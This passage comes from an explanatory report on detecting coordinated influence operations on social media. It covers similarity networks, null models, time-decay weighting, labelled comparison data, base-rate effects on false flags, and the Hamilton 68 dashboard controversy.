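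For the fourth step, most researchers borrow a weight from document search. In its basic form, the weight of item j is

w(j) = ln(N / df(j))

where N is the number of accounts in the data and df(j) is the number that used the item. Multiplying the weight by the number of times account a used the item gives x(a, j), the account's entry for that item. The cosine similarity of accounts a and b is

s(a, b) = Σ x(a, j) x(b, j) / (√Σ x(a, j)² × √Σ x(b, j)²)

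with each sum running over all items. The top of the fraction grows when both accounts use the same items, and the bottom adjusts for how much each account posts. The result runs from 0, for accounts with nothing in common, to 1, for accounts that use the same items in the same proportions.

Suppose that a dataset contains 1,000 accounts and three links.

| Link | Accounts that shared it | Weight | Chance that two random accounts both shared it |
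|---|---|---|---|
| Popular news story | 500 | 0.69 | About 1 in 4 |
| Obscure blog post | 10 | 4.61 | About 1 in 11,000 |
| Page on a new website | 5 | 5.30 | About 1 in 50,000 |

Accounts A and B each shared all three links once, so their similarity is 1. Account C shared only the news story. For A and C, the numerator is 0.69 × 0.69, or 0.48. The denominator is 7.05 for A (the square root of 0.48 + 21.2 + 28.1) times 0.69 for C. Their similarity is therefore about 0.10. Without the weights it would be 0.58, and C would look like a fairly close match. An account that shared only the news story and the blog post would score 0.66 against A.

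The formula can also give a high score on little evidence. If account E in the example shared only the news story, C and E would score 1, the same as A and B, although half the accounts in the data shared that story. Cosine similarity compares only proportions, which is why researchers need the minimum activity rule in the second step.

### Five tests on Twitter

Pacheco and colleagues tried the method on five kinds of behaviour. A handle is the @name of a Twitter account. Its owner can change it, and someone else can then take the old one.

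| Trace | Data | Minimum activity | Links kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handles that several accounts used | Queries to a bot-checking service | 10 queries | All | 7,879 accounts had shared handles |
| Images | Hong Kong protests | 5 tweets with images | Top 1% | 315 accounts in three groups, one for the protests and two against |
| Hashtags in the same order | 2018 US midterm elections | 5 tweets and 5 hashtags in a day | All exact matches | 1,809 accounts, on 617 occasions |
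| Reposts of the same tweets | The White Helmets, Syrian rescue volunteers | 10 reposts | Top 0.5% | Separate groups for and against the White Helmets |
| Posting in the same half-hours | 25 cryptocurrencies | 8 tweets | Top 0.5% | Accounts that seemed to be inflating prices, and much other spam |

Accounts that coordinate aren't necessarily deceiving anyone. On the day that Pacheco and colleagues illustrate for the midterms, the largest group was 404 accounts that posted through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at the president whenever someone died from gun violence. The accounts were calling for stricter gun laws. Other results are hard to explain innocently. Six accounts had passed seven handles among themselves, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and appeared to be raising money from both sides.

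Bot detection would have missed much of this activity. In two of the three tests where Pacheco and colleagues could check, most of the coordinated accounts had bot scores typical of humans.

They also annotated accounts by hand in three tests to see whether the suspicious clusters were coordinated. Nearly all the clusters in the White Helmets data were, but far fewer counted in the cryptocurrency data, where many clusters were coordinating about something else. They had no list of known operation accounts, so they couldn't tell how many the method had missed. When they combined reposts and shared links in the White Helmets data, the two traces produced separate clusters, which they took as a sign of distinct campaigns.

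### Why a threshold is not a definition

In the sixth step, researchers decide how strong a link has to be to count. If they keep the top 0.5 per cent of links, they will always find some suspicious accounts, even in data that contain no operation. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) used labels of this kind for the 2019 British election. The labels counted an account as coordinated if one of the top 1 per cent of similarity scores connected it to another. The researchers note that the labels don't establish whether the accounts were authentic.

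A fixed cut-off score can remove nearly all the links in a network. When Nizzoli and colleagues applied a cut-off of 0.9 to the same election, only six links remained. A fixed cut-off can also suit one kind of trace but not another. Accounts have many more hashtags than reposts in common, so a cut-off that suits hashtags can be far too strict for reposts.

Nizzoli and colleagues therefore treat coordination as a matter of degree. They took the 1 per cent of users who had reposted most, 10,782 accounts that produced 44 per cent of all reposts, and linked accounts according to how similar their reposts were. A statistical filter kept the 276,775 links that stood out from an account's other links, whatever their absolute strength. The researchers then removed links gradually, from the weakest to the strongest, and looked for clusters again at each stage. A degree of 0.9 means that only the strongest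 tenth of the links remain. The degree at which a group breaks up indicates how coordinated it is.

They found seven groups. The Labour and Conservative groups each had many loosely similar accounts around a small, tight core. The most coordinated groups were small ones of activists and political antagonists:

- Campaigners against the "loan charge", a tax aimed at people who had been paid through disguised loans, mostly stayed together up to about 0.9.
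- Women born in the 1950s who were protesting about changes to their state pension age were best described by a value of about 0.8.
- Accounts that attacked Labour over antisemitism held together up to about 0.55.

Ranking clusters only by how tightly coordinated they were would have put a tax protest first. Twitter was less likely to have suspended the pension campaigners' most coordinated members, which may indicate a genuine grassroots campaign. Bot scores were almost unrelated to the degree of coordination.

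The degree of coordination is more informative than a yes-or-no label, but it ranks links between accounts only within a single dataset. A value of 0.9 among the busiest users in an election month isn't equivalent to 0.9 in a quiet discussion of local planning.

### Combining several traces

*Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè and colleagues, 2023) tested earlier researchers' cut-offs on known operations. The researchers used about 49 million tweets by accounts that Twitter had linked to operations from China, Cuba, Iran, Russia, Venezuela, and Egypt and the United Arab Emirates (treated as one). For comparison, they added about 13 million tweets by organic accounts that had discussed similar subjects. They built a network for each of five traces and measured results by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random operation account above a random organic one. An AUC of 0.5 is no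 better than guessing.

| Trace | Earlier cut-off | AUC | AUC after tuning | Share of operation accounts that appear in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast reposts of the same users | Within 10 seconds | 0.53 | 0.62 | 11% (Egypt and UAE) to 71% (Cuba) |
| Reposts of the same tweets | Top 0.5% of links | 0.55 | 0.69 | 58% (China) to 94% (Cuba) |
| Shared links | Top 0.5% of links | 0.61 | 0.72 | 44% (Cuba) to 94% (Russia) |
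| Hashtag sequences | At least 5 hashtags | 0.59 | 0.68 | 17% (China) to 82% (Cuba) |
| Similar text | Similarity of 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 32% (China) to 90% (Russia) |

The tuned scores are optimistic because Luceri and colleagues chose the settings that worked best on accounts whose labels they already knew. Even so, no trace was reliable for every operation. As the last column shows, operations left different traces, and a researcher can't use a trace to catch accounts that don't leave it. Chinese accounts rarely used the same hashtag sequences, while Cuban accounts often did but had fewer links in common.

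Luceri and colleagues then joined the five networks, linking two accounts if any trace linked them. The joined network contained between 84 per cent (China) and 97 per cent (Cuba and Russia) of the operation accounts. They also scored accounts by eigenvector centrality rather than by their strongest link. An account's eigenvector centrality is high if it has links to many others that are themselves well connected, so this picks up accounts that resemble many others slightly, even if they resemble none closely. The average AUC rose to about 0.83. A classifier trained on labelled accounts' positions in the joined network reached about 0.94, but it needs examples of known operations.

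These methods may have benefited from a difference in tweet counts between the two groups. The Chinese operation accounts had an average of about 2,700 tweets each, while the matching organic accounts had about 46, partly because the researchers who collected them took no more than 100 tweets per account. Accounts with thousands of tweets have far more opportunities to overlap. Luceri and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups might differ in how often they posted, so some of the methods' success may come from detecting busy accounts.

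Researchers also have to decide how to combine traces. *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to combine reposts, replies, links, mentions and hashtags. It tests them on Nizzoli and colleagues' election data and on a large Russian operation with its organic comparison accounts.

| Rule for linking two accounts | Accounts left, British election | Accounts left, Russian data |
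|---|---|---|
| At least one trace links them | 39,646 | 6,921 |
| All five traces link them | 257 | 6 |

Requiring all five traces would miss almost every account. Accepting any one trace keeps more accounts, but merging the networks loses the record of which behaviour linked them. Mannocci and colleagues also tried keeping the five networks as separate layers and looking for groups that can extend across several. In most comparisons, this preserved nearly all the groups found from single traces and added new ones, while merging lost more of the original groups. The result depended partly on the clustering software, and merging did better in one test on the British data.

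The overlap between traces also varied. In one analysis of the British data, reposts and mentions identified the same groups, while reposts and replies identified entirely different ones. A second trace therefore doesn't always add independent evidence of coordination.

### What chance would produce

A null model is a simulation of what the data would look like if the accounts were unconnected. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) built one for reposts, hashtags and links in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*. They list the data with one row for each time an account used an item, then shuffle the items across the rows. This randomizes which accounts used which items but keeps each account as active and each item as popular as before. The similarity between accounts that remains after shuffling is what activity and popularity alone would produce.

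A full shuffle for every comparison would take too long, so Silva and colleagues approximate it. For each pair of activity levels, they draw random items for two representative accounts 100,000 times and record the similarity each time. The p-value of a real pair is

p = (1 + β) / (1 + B)

where B is the number of draws and β is the number in which the random accounts were at least as similar as the real ones. If 999 of the 100,000 random pairs match or beat the real pair, p is about 0.01.

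Accounting for how active accounts are makes a large difference to which pairs look suspicious. In the hashtag data for a Cuban operation, the median similarity expected by chance between two equally active accounts rises from about 0.2 when each has used 10 hashtags to more than 0.9 when each has used 500. Silva and colleagues compare two pairs with a similarity of about 0.74. Chance would rarely make the less active pair so alike (p < 0.01), but would usually make the more active pair even more alike (p > 0.9). A fixed similarity cut-off treats both pairs the same. In a sample of roughly 800,000 linked pairs, fewer than 1 per cent had a p-value below 0.01.

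Silva and colleagues conclude that the busier pair is not coordinated, but the test cannot show this. A high p-value means only that the similarity is no evidence of coordination, and the same person could still run both accounts.

The researchers combine the p-values from the three traces by either keeping the smallest or multiplying them. Suppose one pair of accounts has p-values of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.5, and another has 0.03, 1 and 1. Keeping the smallest makes the second pair look more suspicious. Multiplying gives 0.001 for the first pair and 0.03 for the second, so the pair with two moderately surprising overlaps looks more suspicious. The researchers then combine each account's results across all its partners in the same two ways.

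Multiplying at both stages worked best, with an average AUC of about 0.75 across nine operations. AUCs ranged from 1.0 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one. Silva and colleagues did not compare their model with other detectors. Luceri and colleagues used different operations and rules, so comparing their 0.83 with this 0.75 doesn't show which method is better. Silva and colleagues also scored only sufficiently active accounts, which left 124 of the 699 operation accounts in one Chinese dataset.

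The combined numbers are useful for ranking accounts but are not true probabilities. Multiplying is valid only if the traces are independent, but people who share a campaign's links probably use its hashtags too. The model also estimates popularity from data that include the operation's own posts, so a large operation can make the items it promotes look normal. It doesn't account for topics or communities either, so two strangers who both care about pensions will overlap far more than a random shuffle predicts.

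### Time windows

Researchers often count only actions that occur close together in time. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) quotes the usual reasoning that many accounts may share the same link but are unlikely to do so repeatedly within a short time unless they are coordinating. An earlier study of the White Helmets linked accounts that reposted a tweet within ten seconds of its publication.

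A short time window excludes many coincidences but also misses operators who work at a human pace. In Luceri and colleagues' tests, the fast-repost trace did better with a limit of 60 seconds than with 10. Pacheco and colleagues chose half-hour periods for cryptocurrency posts because shorter ones produced too few matches and whole days produced too many false ones. Mannocci and colleagues used overlapping windows of six hours for the election and seven days for the Russian data, which cover nine years.

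Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, replace the window with a gradual decline. Each time two accounts use the same item, the link between them grows by

e^(−βΔt) / (n − 1)

where Δt is the time between the two actions, n is the number of accounts that used the item, and β sets how quickly the evidence fades. (This β is unrelated to the one in the null model.) Suppose that 11 accounts use a hashtag and that β halves the evidence every ten minutes. Two accounts that post it ten minutes apart add 0.05 to their link, while two that post it an hour apart add about 0.002. If 10,001 accounts had used the hashtag, the first pair would add only 0.00005. Repeated matches add up, so slow but persistent cooperation can still produce a strong link. Each kind of behaviour has its own layer and its own β,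 which the researchers set without labelled data by choosing the value that divides the network most clearly into groups.

Iannucci and colleagues compared 20 methods on 26 labelled operations. Their main measure rewards large groups that consist mostly of operation accounts.

| Method | Average rank on the main measure (1 = best) |
|---|---|
| Gradual decline, four layers | 3.1 |
| Mentions of the same users within sliding windows | 3.4 |
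| Gradual decline, reposts only | 5.9 |
| Reposts within 60 seconds | 11.1 |
| Reposts within 30 seconds | 12.8 |
| Reposts within 10 seconds | 13.7 |

The gradual model clearly beat the short fixed windows for reposts, but it only narrowly beat the best fixed-window method, which uses only mentions. That simpler method came first when Iannucci and colleagues averaged ranks over all six of their measures. They had also devised the main measure themselves. Combining layers sometimes split groups that one trace had found whole, so an analyst might find part of an operation and miss the rest. But with several layers, the analyst doesn't need to know in advance which behaviour will reveal the operators.

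### Video platforms

Methods developed for Twitter depend on exact matches, such as the same link or the same tweet. TikTok users constantly copy one another's videos with small changes, and the platform encourages them to. When someone downloads a video, crops it and uploads it again, the new post gets a new music identifier, although viewers see essentially the same video.

Wohlert, Vega and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordination on Short-Video Platforms*, adapted the network method to TikTok. They analysed 24,463 posts from the two weeks before Germany's vote in the 2024 European elections, all with hashtags associated with political parties. They built one layer each for hashtag sequences, descriptions, web addresses, music identifiers, identical speech, partly matching speech and similar images. To set the cut-offs for speech and images, they had two German speakers judge 20 pairs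 of videos.

Each layer had its own strengths and blind spots:

- **Descriptions and hashtags** revealed groups of accounts with similar usernames, such as a woman's name followed by numbers. Many posted clips from talk shows and stopped after the election, and in one group the same person appeared on several accounts. But hashtags also linked a party's supporters with critics who used its hashtag to attack it.
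- **Speech** identified copies that the music identifier missed. About 70 per cent of the links based on identical speech did not appear in the music layer. TikTok supplied transcripts for only 5,690 of the posts, however.
- **Images** matched some reused clips, but the software missed many copies with visual changes and linked unrelated videos that had long stretches of black screen.

Looking for matches within short time windows was less useful than looking for repeated matches. Accounts in the same group often posted similar material over a longer period, so a limit of a few minutes missed much of the group. For hashtag sequences and descriptions, Wohlert and colleagues got the clearest clusters by requiring at least ten matches between two accounts. They found no clear groups that coordinated in a characteristic way across many layers, although they had expected to.

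The researchers had no list of confirmed operations to check against, so they describe the clusters as potential coordination. The accounts that showed the same person under different names are the strongest evidence, because that pattern suggests false identity as well as similar content.

### Synchrony without a hidden controller

People who have never been in contact can behave alike. Di Marco and colleagues point to viral trends, memes and hashtags that spread through shared identity or emotion. Several studies have measured how similarly ordinary users behave.

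TikTok's recommendations are one source of similarity between accounts. About half the users in Wohlert and colleagues' data had used the same music as another user, probably often because TikTok suggests tracks when people make a video. One large cluster formed around the song "L'amour Toujours". On 19 May 2024, three weeks before the election, a video appeared showing people in a German bar shouting racist words to the song, which caused a national outcry. The accounts in the cluster supported the right-wing party and spread the same message, but they were still active long afterwards and showed no clear signs of automation. Wohlert and colleagues think the song may simply have given the party's supporters something to rally around.

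Political interest has a similar effect on text platforms. When Mannocci and colleagues merged all five traces in the Russian data, one version of the analysis produced these three largest groups:

| Group size | Accounts from the Russian operation | Organic comparison accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 475 | 0% | 100% |
| 382 | 100% | 0% |
| 370 | 3% | 97% |

Operators and ordinary users rarely ended up in the same group, which Mannocci and colleagues take as evidence that the method works. But two of the three largest groups were organic, so an analyst who saw only the unlabeled network would not know which of the three to report. The comparison accounts came from searches for the operation's own hashtags, which may have made them more alike than a random sample would be.

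The null model scored 0.34 on one Iranian operation. A score below 0.5 means that the model usually ranked organic accounts as more suspicious than the operation's own. The model had already adjusted for activity and popularity, so the remaining similarity among organic accounts must have had another cause. Shared interests, which the model does not account for, are a plausible one.

Breaking news is likely to cause the same problem, particularly with short time windows. Thousands of people may share a story within minutes, and Pacheco and colleagues point out that the share buttons on news websites fill in the same text for each of them. In the first few minutes only a handful of accounts will have shared the link, so a method that calculates weights separately for each window will treat it as rare.

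Comparison accounts can therefore change a study's conclusion. As an example, Silva and colleagues cite a 2025 re-examination of the claim that different states had coordinated their operations on Twitter. Wang and colleagues made a claim of this kind.

### Coordination that leaves little similarity

Operators can also make their accounts look less alike through dilution, in which the accounts perform many irrelevant actions so that the actions they have in common make up a small part of the total. Iannucci and colleagues expect this to work best against methods that merge all behaviour into one network, which is partly why they keep the layers separate. Accounts that post very little escape most of these methods because researchers remove them at the second step.

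Operators can also hide coordination by varying the wording of their posts. Pacheco and colleagues anticipated in 2020 that operators would use language models to paraphrase messages. They compared hashtag sequences because they expected paraphrased posts to keep the hashtags needed to reach a chosen audience. That is still a conjecture, and an operator who knows of it can vary the hashtags too. Text similarity was already the weakest trace of coordination in Luceri and colleagues' tests, but they used operations that Twitter had removed before ChatGPT existed, so the results can't show how much coordination AI-written text would hide.

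Researchers could compare what posts argue instead of how they are worded, and Pacheco and colleagues list stance and narrative among the features the method can use. Paraphrasing would then be less effective at hiding coordination. But the comparison would also link more people who hold the same opinion, so researchers would need an even better estimate of how alike unconnected supporters of a cause normally are.

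## Testing detectors against organic accounts

Similarity networks produce lists of suspected accounts. To find out how many of these accounts belong to an operation, researchers need accounts whose status they already know. In practice, they rely on labels based on people's judgments.

Platforms label accounts as operations partly on the basis of private records. Twitter published the posts of the accounts it removed but not those records, so researchers have to trust its labels. Silva and colleagues state that they assume the listed accounts were coordinated. Mannocci and colleagues treat the labels as ground truth and count every comparison account as uncoordinated.

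Researchers assign the label "organic" themselves, usually to accounts that discussed the same subjects as a known operation but that the platform did not name as part of it. An account labeled "organic" may therefore be part of an information operation without having been detected.

### How researchers build the comparison

Several recent studies use the labelled data of Seckin and colleagues, who also proposed the six elements of an operation. They started with 26 campaigns that Twitter had attributed to 16 state actors, and built a separate set of control data for each:

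1. They listed every hashtag that the operation's accounts had used.
2. They searched for other accounts that had used the same hashtag on the same date. If an operation's account posted #election on 10 September 2019, anyone else who did so that day could become a control account.
3. They collected up to 100 of each control account's posts from that date, whatever the subject.

This produced more than 13 million posts by about 303,000 control accounts. Earlier researchers often used weaker comparisons. One team compared operations with members of the US Congress and the British Parliament, among other groups, but a detector can separate trolls from legislators without learning much about trolls. Others collected only posts on the operation's topics, which made organic users seem to discuss nothing else.

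Seckin and colleagues also measured how well the control data cover each campaign. In the median campaign, control accounts had interacted with 17 per cent of the accounts that the operation mentioned, replied to or reposted. They had used 31 per cent of its hashtags and posted on 44 per cent of the days it was active. In one Iranian campaign, coverage of accounts and hashtags was only 3 per cent. A typical campaign therefore has no organic posts for comparison on more than half of its active days, so a detector may learn to recognise particular dates or news events.

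The other limits can push a detector's score in either direction.

| Limit of the data | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Operation accounts have complete histories, control accounts only selected days | Too high, because the detector can succeed by recognising long histories |
| Popular hashtags bring in unusually busy users | Uncertain, because error rates for busy users may not hold for quiet ones |
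| Some operation accounts used no hashtags | Uncertain, because these accounts may have no good organic counterpart |
| Control data may contain spam networks that nobody has labelled | Too low, because a correct detection counts as a false flag |
| Hijacked accounts' posts from before the hijacking carry the operation label | Too low, because a detector that treats those posts as genuine loses marks |

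The same difference in history may have helped the similarity networks. Liu, Halder and colleagues (*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns*, 2026) tried to reduce this bias by limiting operation accounts to 100 posts a day as well. In one Chinese dataset, that still left about 315 posts per operation account and 60 per control account, because operation accounts appeared on more days.

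Seckin and colleagues illustrate the spam problem with #crypto. If an operation used that hashtag once, the control data may include a ring of accounts that one spammer runs to push up the price of a cryptocurrency. A good detector of coordination should find the ring, but the test will count each account in it as a false positive. A detector trained on these labels may also learn to treat such rings as organic.

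### Judging one account at a time

Similarity networks classify an account by comparing it with others. Other detectors use only an account's own history, so they can in principle catch an operator whose colleagues are unknown.

Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) built a detector for Reddit in *Beyond Content*. In 2018 Reddit listed 944 accounts it suspected of links to the Internet Research Agency. The researchers could still retrieve activity for only 147 of them, and 99 had enough to analyse. The comparison group was 11,965 organic accounts.

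The researchers described each account's history as a series of situations and choices. There are 12 situations, such as having just received a reply that disagrees, and six possible choices in each: wait for a reply, start a thread, comment on a thread, or answer someone's comment by agreeing, disagreeing or staying neutral. The researchers estimated how likely each account was to make each choice in each situation, which gave 72 numbers per account. They then trained a classifier on these numbers to separate trolls from organic users. The classifier didn't see the text of posts, although the researchers had used a language model to judge whether replies agreed or disagreed.

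The comparison classifier used only the text. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for trolls and the F1 for organic users. For trolls, F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of trolls caught) into 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The F1 for organic users is calculated the same way.

| Actions the detector could see | Best score from choices | Score from text |
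|---|---|---|
| First 3 | 91.4% | 74.2% |
| First 50 | 94.4% | 89.7% |
| All | 94.9% | 91.2% |

Trolls were easy to recognise early because they often started several threads at once, while new organic users tended to begin by replying to others. In the largest group of trolls (50 accounts), the typical account chose to start a thread about 85 per cent of the time.

Part of this difference may come from how the researchers chose the organic accounts. They drew them from 15 Reddit communities on subjects such as news, politics and human rights, where most activity consists of comments. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations*, learned a score from the mix of actions in each of four Twitter operations and applied the scores to similar Reddit data. Three of the scores ranked IRA accounts above organic ones with an AUC of 0.94 (0.5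 is no better than guessing), while the fourth, from a Chinese operation, had an AUC of 0.06. All four in effect sorted accounts by their ratio of new posts to comments, so an ordinary user who mostly submits funny pictures could look like a troll.

The detector always classified three of the 99 accounts listed as trolls as organic. These three mostly replied to other people, and Schneider and colleagues found no clear sign of state influence in what they wrote. Reddit may have listed them by mistake, in which case the detector was right. Reddit may also have had private evidence, such as IP addresses, or the accounts may have been operators' personal ones.

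Ariyarathne and colleagues measure how much an account's habits change, and they tested this method on 32 Twitter campaigns. They summarised each account in 20 numbers for how often its activity changed a little or a lot from one session to the next, and classified it by the labelled accounts it most resembled. The average F1 was 0.88, compared with 0.76 for a method based on synchronised posting, 0.56 for one based on shared hashtags and 0.53 for one based on shared reposts.

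Those baselines were weak. The researchers used equal numbers of operation and control accounts, so flagging every account would give an F1 of 0.67, and two of the three baselines averaged less than that. But on fox8, the network of ChatGPT-powered bots, the baselines that look for synchronised posting and shared reposts both scored 0.99, while the new method scored 0.94.

Their method also had an advantage that it wouldn't have in practice. To test each account, the researchers trained the method on all the others in the same campaign. Accounts in one campaign change their habits in similar ways, but campaigns differ from one another. The score of 0.88 therefore shows that the method can find more members of an operation when many are already known, but not how well it would find a new operation. Schneider and colleagues studied only one operation, so they could not test this either.

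### Campaigns the detector has not seen

In *Unraveling the Web of Disinformation* (2024), Saeed, Ali and colleagues trained a detector on one Twitter campaign at a time and tested it on all the others. The IRA accounts that Twitter released in October 2018 made the best training set. With them, the detector caught 24,247 of 25,667 accounts from other campaigns, or 94 per cent. It also wrongly flagged 11 of 629 organic accounts, more than with any other training set. Most training sets produced no false flags. Some small campaigns made poor training sets, including a Russian one with only three accounts.

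This is good evidence that state-linked operations on Twitter had a lot in common. But Twitter found all these campaigns itself, probably because they had traits its investigators knew to look for, and operations it missed may not share those traits.

Applying a detector to a new platform is a harder test. Tian and Rizoiu trained detectors on Twitter operations and tested them on 96 IRA accounts on Reddit, without using Reddit labels. Detectors that used the content of posts did much worse across platforms. The best fell from an AUC of 0.98 within Reddit to 0.81. A detector that used only the timing and type of actions reached 0.94.

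Time of day accounted for most of the detection performance. Internet Research Agency (IRA) accounts on Twitter and Reddit concentrated their posts in Moscow office hours, while organic users spread theirs through the day. Posting hours alone gave an AUC of up to 0.92. The number of posts was misleading, because IRA accounts posted more than organic users on Twitter but less on Reddit. A score that treated frequent posting as suspicious had an AUC of 0.125 on Reddit, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

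An AUC measures how well a detector ranks accounts, but a platform also needs a cut-off to decide which ones to act on. Tian and Rizoiu's detector caught 43 or 68 per cent of the IRA accounts, depending on the classifier, at a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of organic accounts. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, a version that used only daily and weekly schedules caught 9 or 47 per cent. A cut-off chosen on Reddit wrongly flagged 99 per cent of organic accounts on Twitter.

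The organic Reddit users that the model flagged typically posted four times as much on weekdays as at weekends, while other organic users posted about as much at weekends as on weekdays. On this measure, people who post during office hours, perhaps because they run an account for an employer, look like troll farm staff. On Telegram, where no labels exist, the model flagged 67 per cent of 91 verified channels, compared with 43.5 per cent of 23 channels that drew on many of the same sources as Iranian news outlets.

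### The base-rate problem

Many tests use equal or nearly equal numbers of operation and organic accounts. Operation accounts are rare on real platforms, so a larger share of the accounts a detector flags there will be organic, even if its error rates are the same as in the test.

Suppose a platform has 1 million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to an operation. A detector that flags 90 per cent of the operation's accounts and only 1 per cent of the others would produce 900 correct flags and 9,990 false ones. Only about 8 per cent of the flags would be correct, so a moderator who suspended every flagged account would suspend about eleven ordinary accounts for each one that belonged to the operation.

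In general, if π is the share of accounts that belong to the operation, r the share of them that the detector catches, and f the share of organic accounts that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The same detector gives very different results as π changes:

| Operation accounts per million | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
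| 500,000 (equal groups) | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

One version of Schneider and colleagues' detector, which used only ten actions per account, caught 89 per cent of trolls and wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of organic users. The test had equal numbers of trolls and organic users, so 91 per cent of the flags were correct. If there were 1,000 trolls among a million accounts, the same error rates would produce about 85,000 false flags, and only 1 per cent of all flags would be correct.

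Liu and colleagues kept closer to the proportions in Seckin and colleagues' data, which vary between campaigns. They compared their detector with one that uses a language model to judge posts.

| | Egypt | China |
|---|---|---|
| Operation accounts / organic accounts | 219 / 242 | 537 / 28,445 |
| Language model: AUC | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Language model: share of flags that are right | 69% | 12% |
| Liu and colleagues' detector: AUC | 0.78 | 0.93 |
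| Liu and colleagues' detector: share of flags that are right | 61% | 84% |

The language model ranked accounts much better in the Chinese data, but most of its flags there were wrong because organic accounts outnumbered the operation's by more than fifty to one. Liu and colleagues' detector scores an account by how unusual its posting times are, then adjusts the score using a language model's assessment. In the Chinese data, its AUC was only slightly higher than the language model's, and it made far fewer false flags but caught only 47 per cent of the operation's accounts. It learned without labels, but the researchers used labelled accounts to choose the cut-off, which nobody could do for an unknown operation.

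For half the flags to be right in the first example, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.09 per cent of organic accounts. Small tests can't establish a rate that low. With most of their training sets, Saeed and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged none of 629 organic accounts, but a detector with a true error rate of nearly 0.5 per cent could get the same result by chance. That rate would mean almost 5,000 false flags per million organic accounts. Ruling out a rate above 0.09 per cent with the usual 95 per cent confidence would take a test of more than 3,000 organic accounts with no errors.

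A second test helps if it makes different mistakes. If another detector with the same error rates checked the 10,890 flagged accounts, it would flag 810 of the operators and about 100 of the others, so 89 per cent of its flags would be right. This assumes that the two tests err independently, which is as doubtful here as when researchers multiply p-values from several traces. Other kinds of evidence, such as a shared device or a stolen photograph, help more. Schneider and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases to analysts rather than removing accounts automatically.

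### Hamilton 68

In August 2017 the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund think tank in Washington, launched a public dashboard called Hamilton 68. It showed which hashtags, topics and links were popular among about 600 Twitter accounts that the Alliance linked to Russian influence. The Alliance kept the list of accounts secret. Journalists and senators cited the dashboard as evidence of what Russia was promoting.

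The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* describes how its researchers chose the accounts. They began with three networks of thousands of accounts each:

- openly pro-Russian users and their followers;
- users who had spread disinformation in step with the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik;
- accounts that seemed to use automation to boost others in Russian influence networks.

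They then selected the accounts that interacted most with the rest of their network or most resembled their starting accounts. The method therefore measured closeness to a pro-Russian network. An American who sincerely agreed with Russia about Syria and frequently shared RT articles could qualify, and according to the document, some of the users might not know they were part of such a network.

The same document claims that the list was "at least 98 percent accurate", so as many as 12 accounts might not belong. This figure refers to whether accounts were relevant to the network, not how many were Russian. The Alliance said it kept the list secret because it didn't want to name even one account wrongly and expected the users to change their behaviour if they knew that someone was watching.

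In late 2017, Twitter used data requests from the Hamilton 68 dashboard to work out which 644 accounts it tracked. The journalist Matt Taibbi published the company's internal emails about the list in Racket News in January 2023. Only 36 of the accounts had registered in Russia, and many of those had links to RT. Staff concluded that most of the accounts belonged to legitimate users, largely in the United States, Canada and Britain, and that between a fifth and a third were spammy or nearly inactive. One wrote that the accounts were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots". Yoel Roth, later Twitter's head of trust and safety, wanted to tell the Alliance for Securing Democracy, which ran the dashboard, that Twitter would publish the list if the Alliance didn't. Colleagues urged caution, and Twitter did not publicly challenge the dashboard. Several people on the list were furious when Taibbi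 contacted them.

In its reply, the Alliance for Securing Democracy says that it never described all the accounts as Russian or as bots, that it had looked for networks that amplified Russian propaganda "wittingly or unwittingly", and that reporters had ignored its explanations. While the dashboard was running, the Alliance did publish a clarification, *How to Interpret the Hamilton 68 Dashboard*, which states that the dashboard did not "track bots". The reply adds that the dashboard's most common subjects were usually Ukraine, Russia and Syria. It also says that the team did not individually review or verify every account, which is hard to reconcile with the original methodology's statement that the researchers "manually reviewed the final list".

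Taibbi calls Hamilton 68 a scam. The published methodology is evidence against that, because it disclosed from the start that the list included people Russia did not control. Registration in Russia is also a weak test of Russian control, because IRA staff posed as Americans. But the charge of mislabelling is largely fair. "Linked to Russian influence" had a different meaning in the methodology than in a headline, and the Alliance kept the dashboard running for more than a year after the confusion began. Covucci reports in *Why there's an uproar over 'Russian' tracking board Hamilton 68* that Clint Watts, one of the project's founders, said in February 2018 that he was "not convinced on this bot thing".

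The dashboard also had no control data. It counted how often the listed accounts used a hashtag, but not how often other accounts did. When #ReleaseTheMemo, a campaign by supporters of Donald Trump, rose to the top in January 2018, viewers couldn't tell whether the listed accounts were driving the campaign or joining one that was already popular. Twitter later found more than 5,000 uses of the hashtag by accounts it tied to foreign operations. The Alliance itself judged at the time that Russian-linked accounts probably made up a very small share of the activity.

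The Alliance closed the dashboard in December 2018. Its successor, Hamilton 2.0, follows only official and state-backed accounts. Their owners are publicly known, so anyone can check the list.

### What outsiders can still check

Researchers can test most of the claims about detectors because Twitter published data on information operations. Luceri and colleagues count more than 141 datasets from 21 countries, each containing every tweet the accounts had posted. According to DiResta, Twitter released the last six to a group of approved researchers on 26 October 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought the company. Seckin and colleagues report that the operation data are no longer public, and that collecting new data has become prohibitively expensive because Twitter ended free access to its programming interface.

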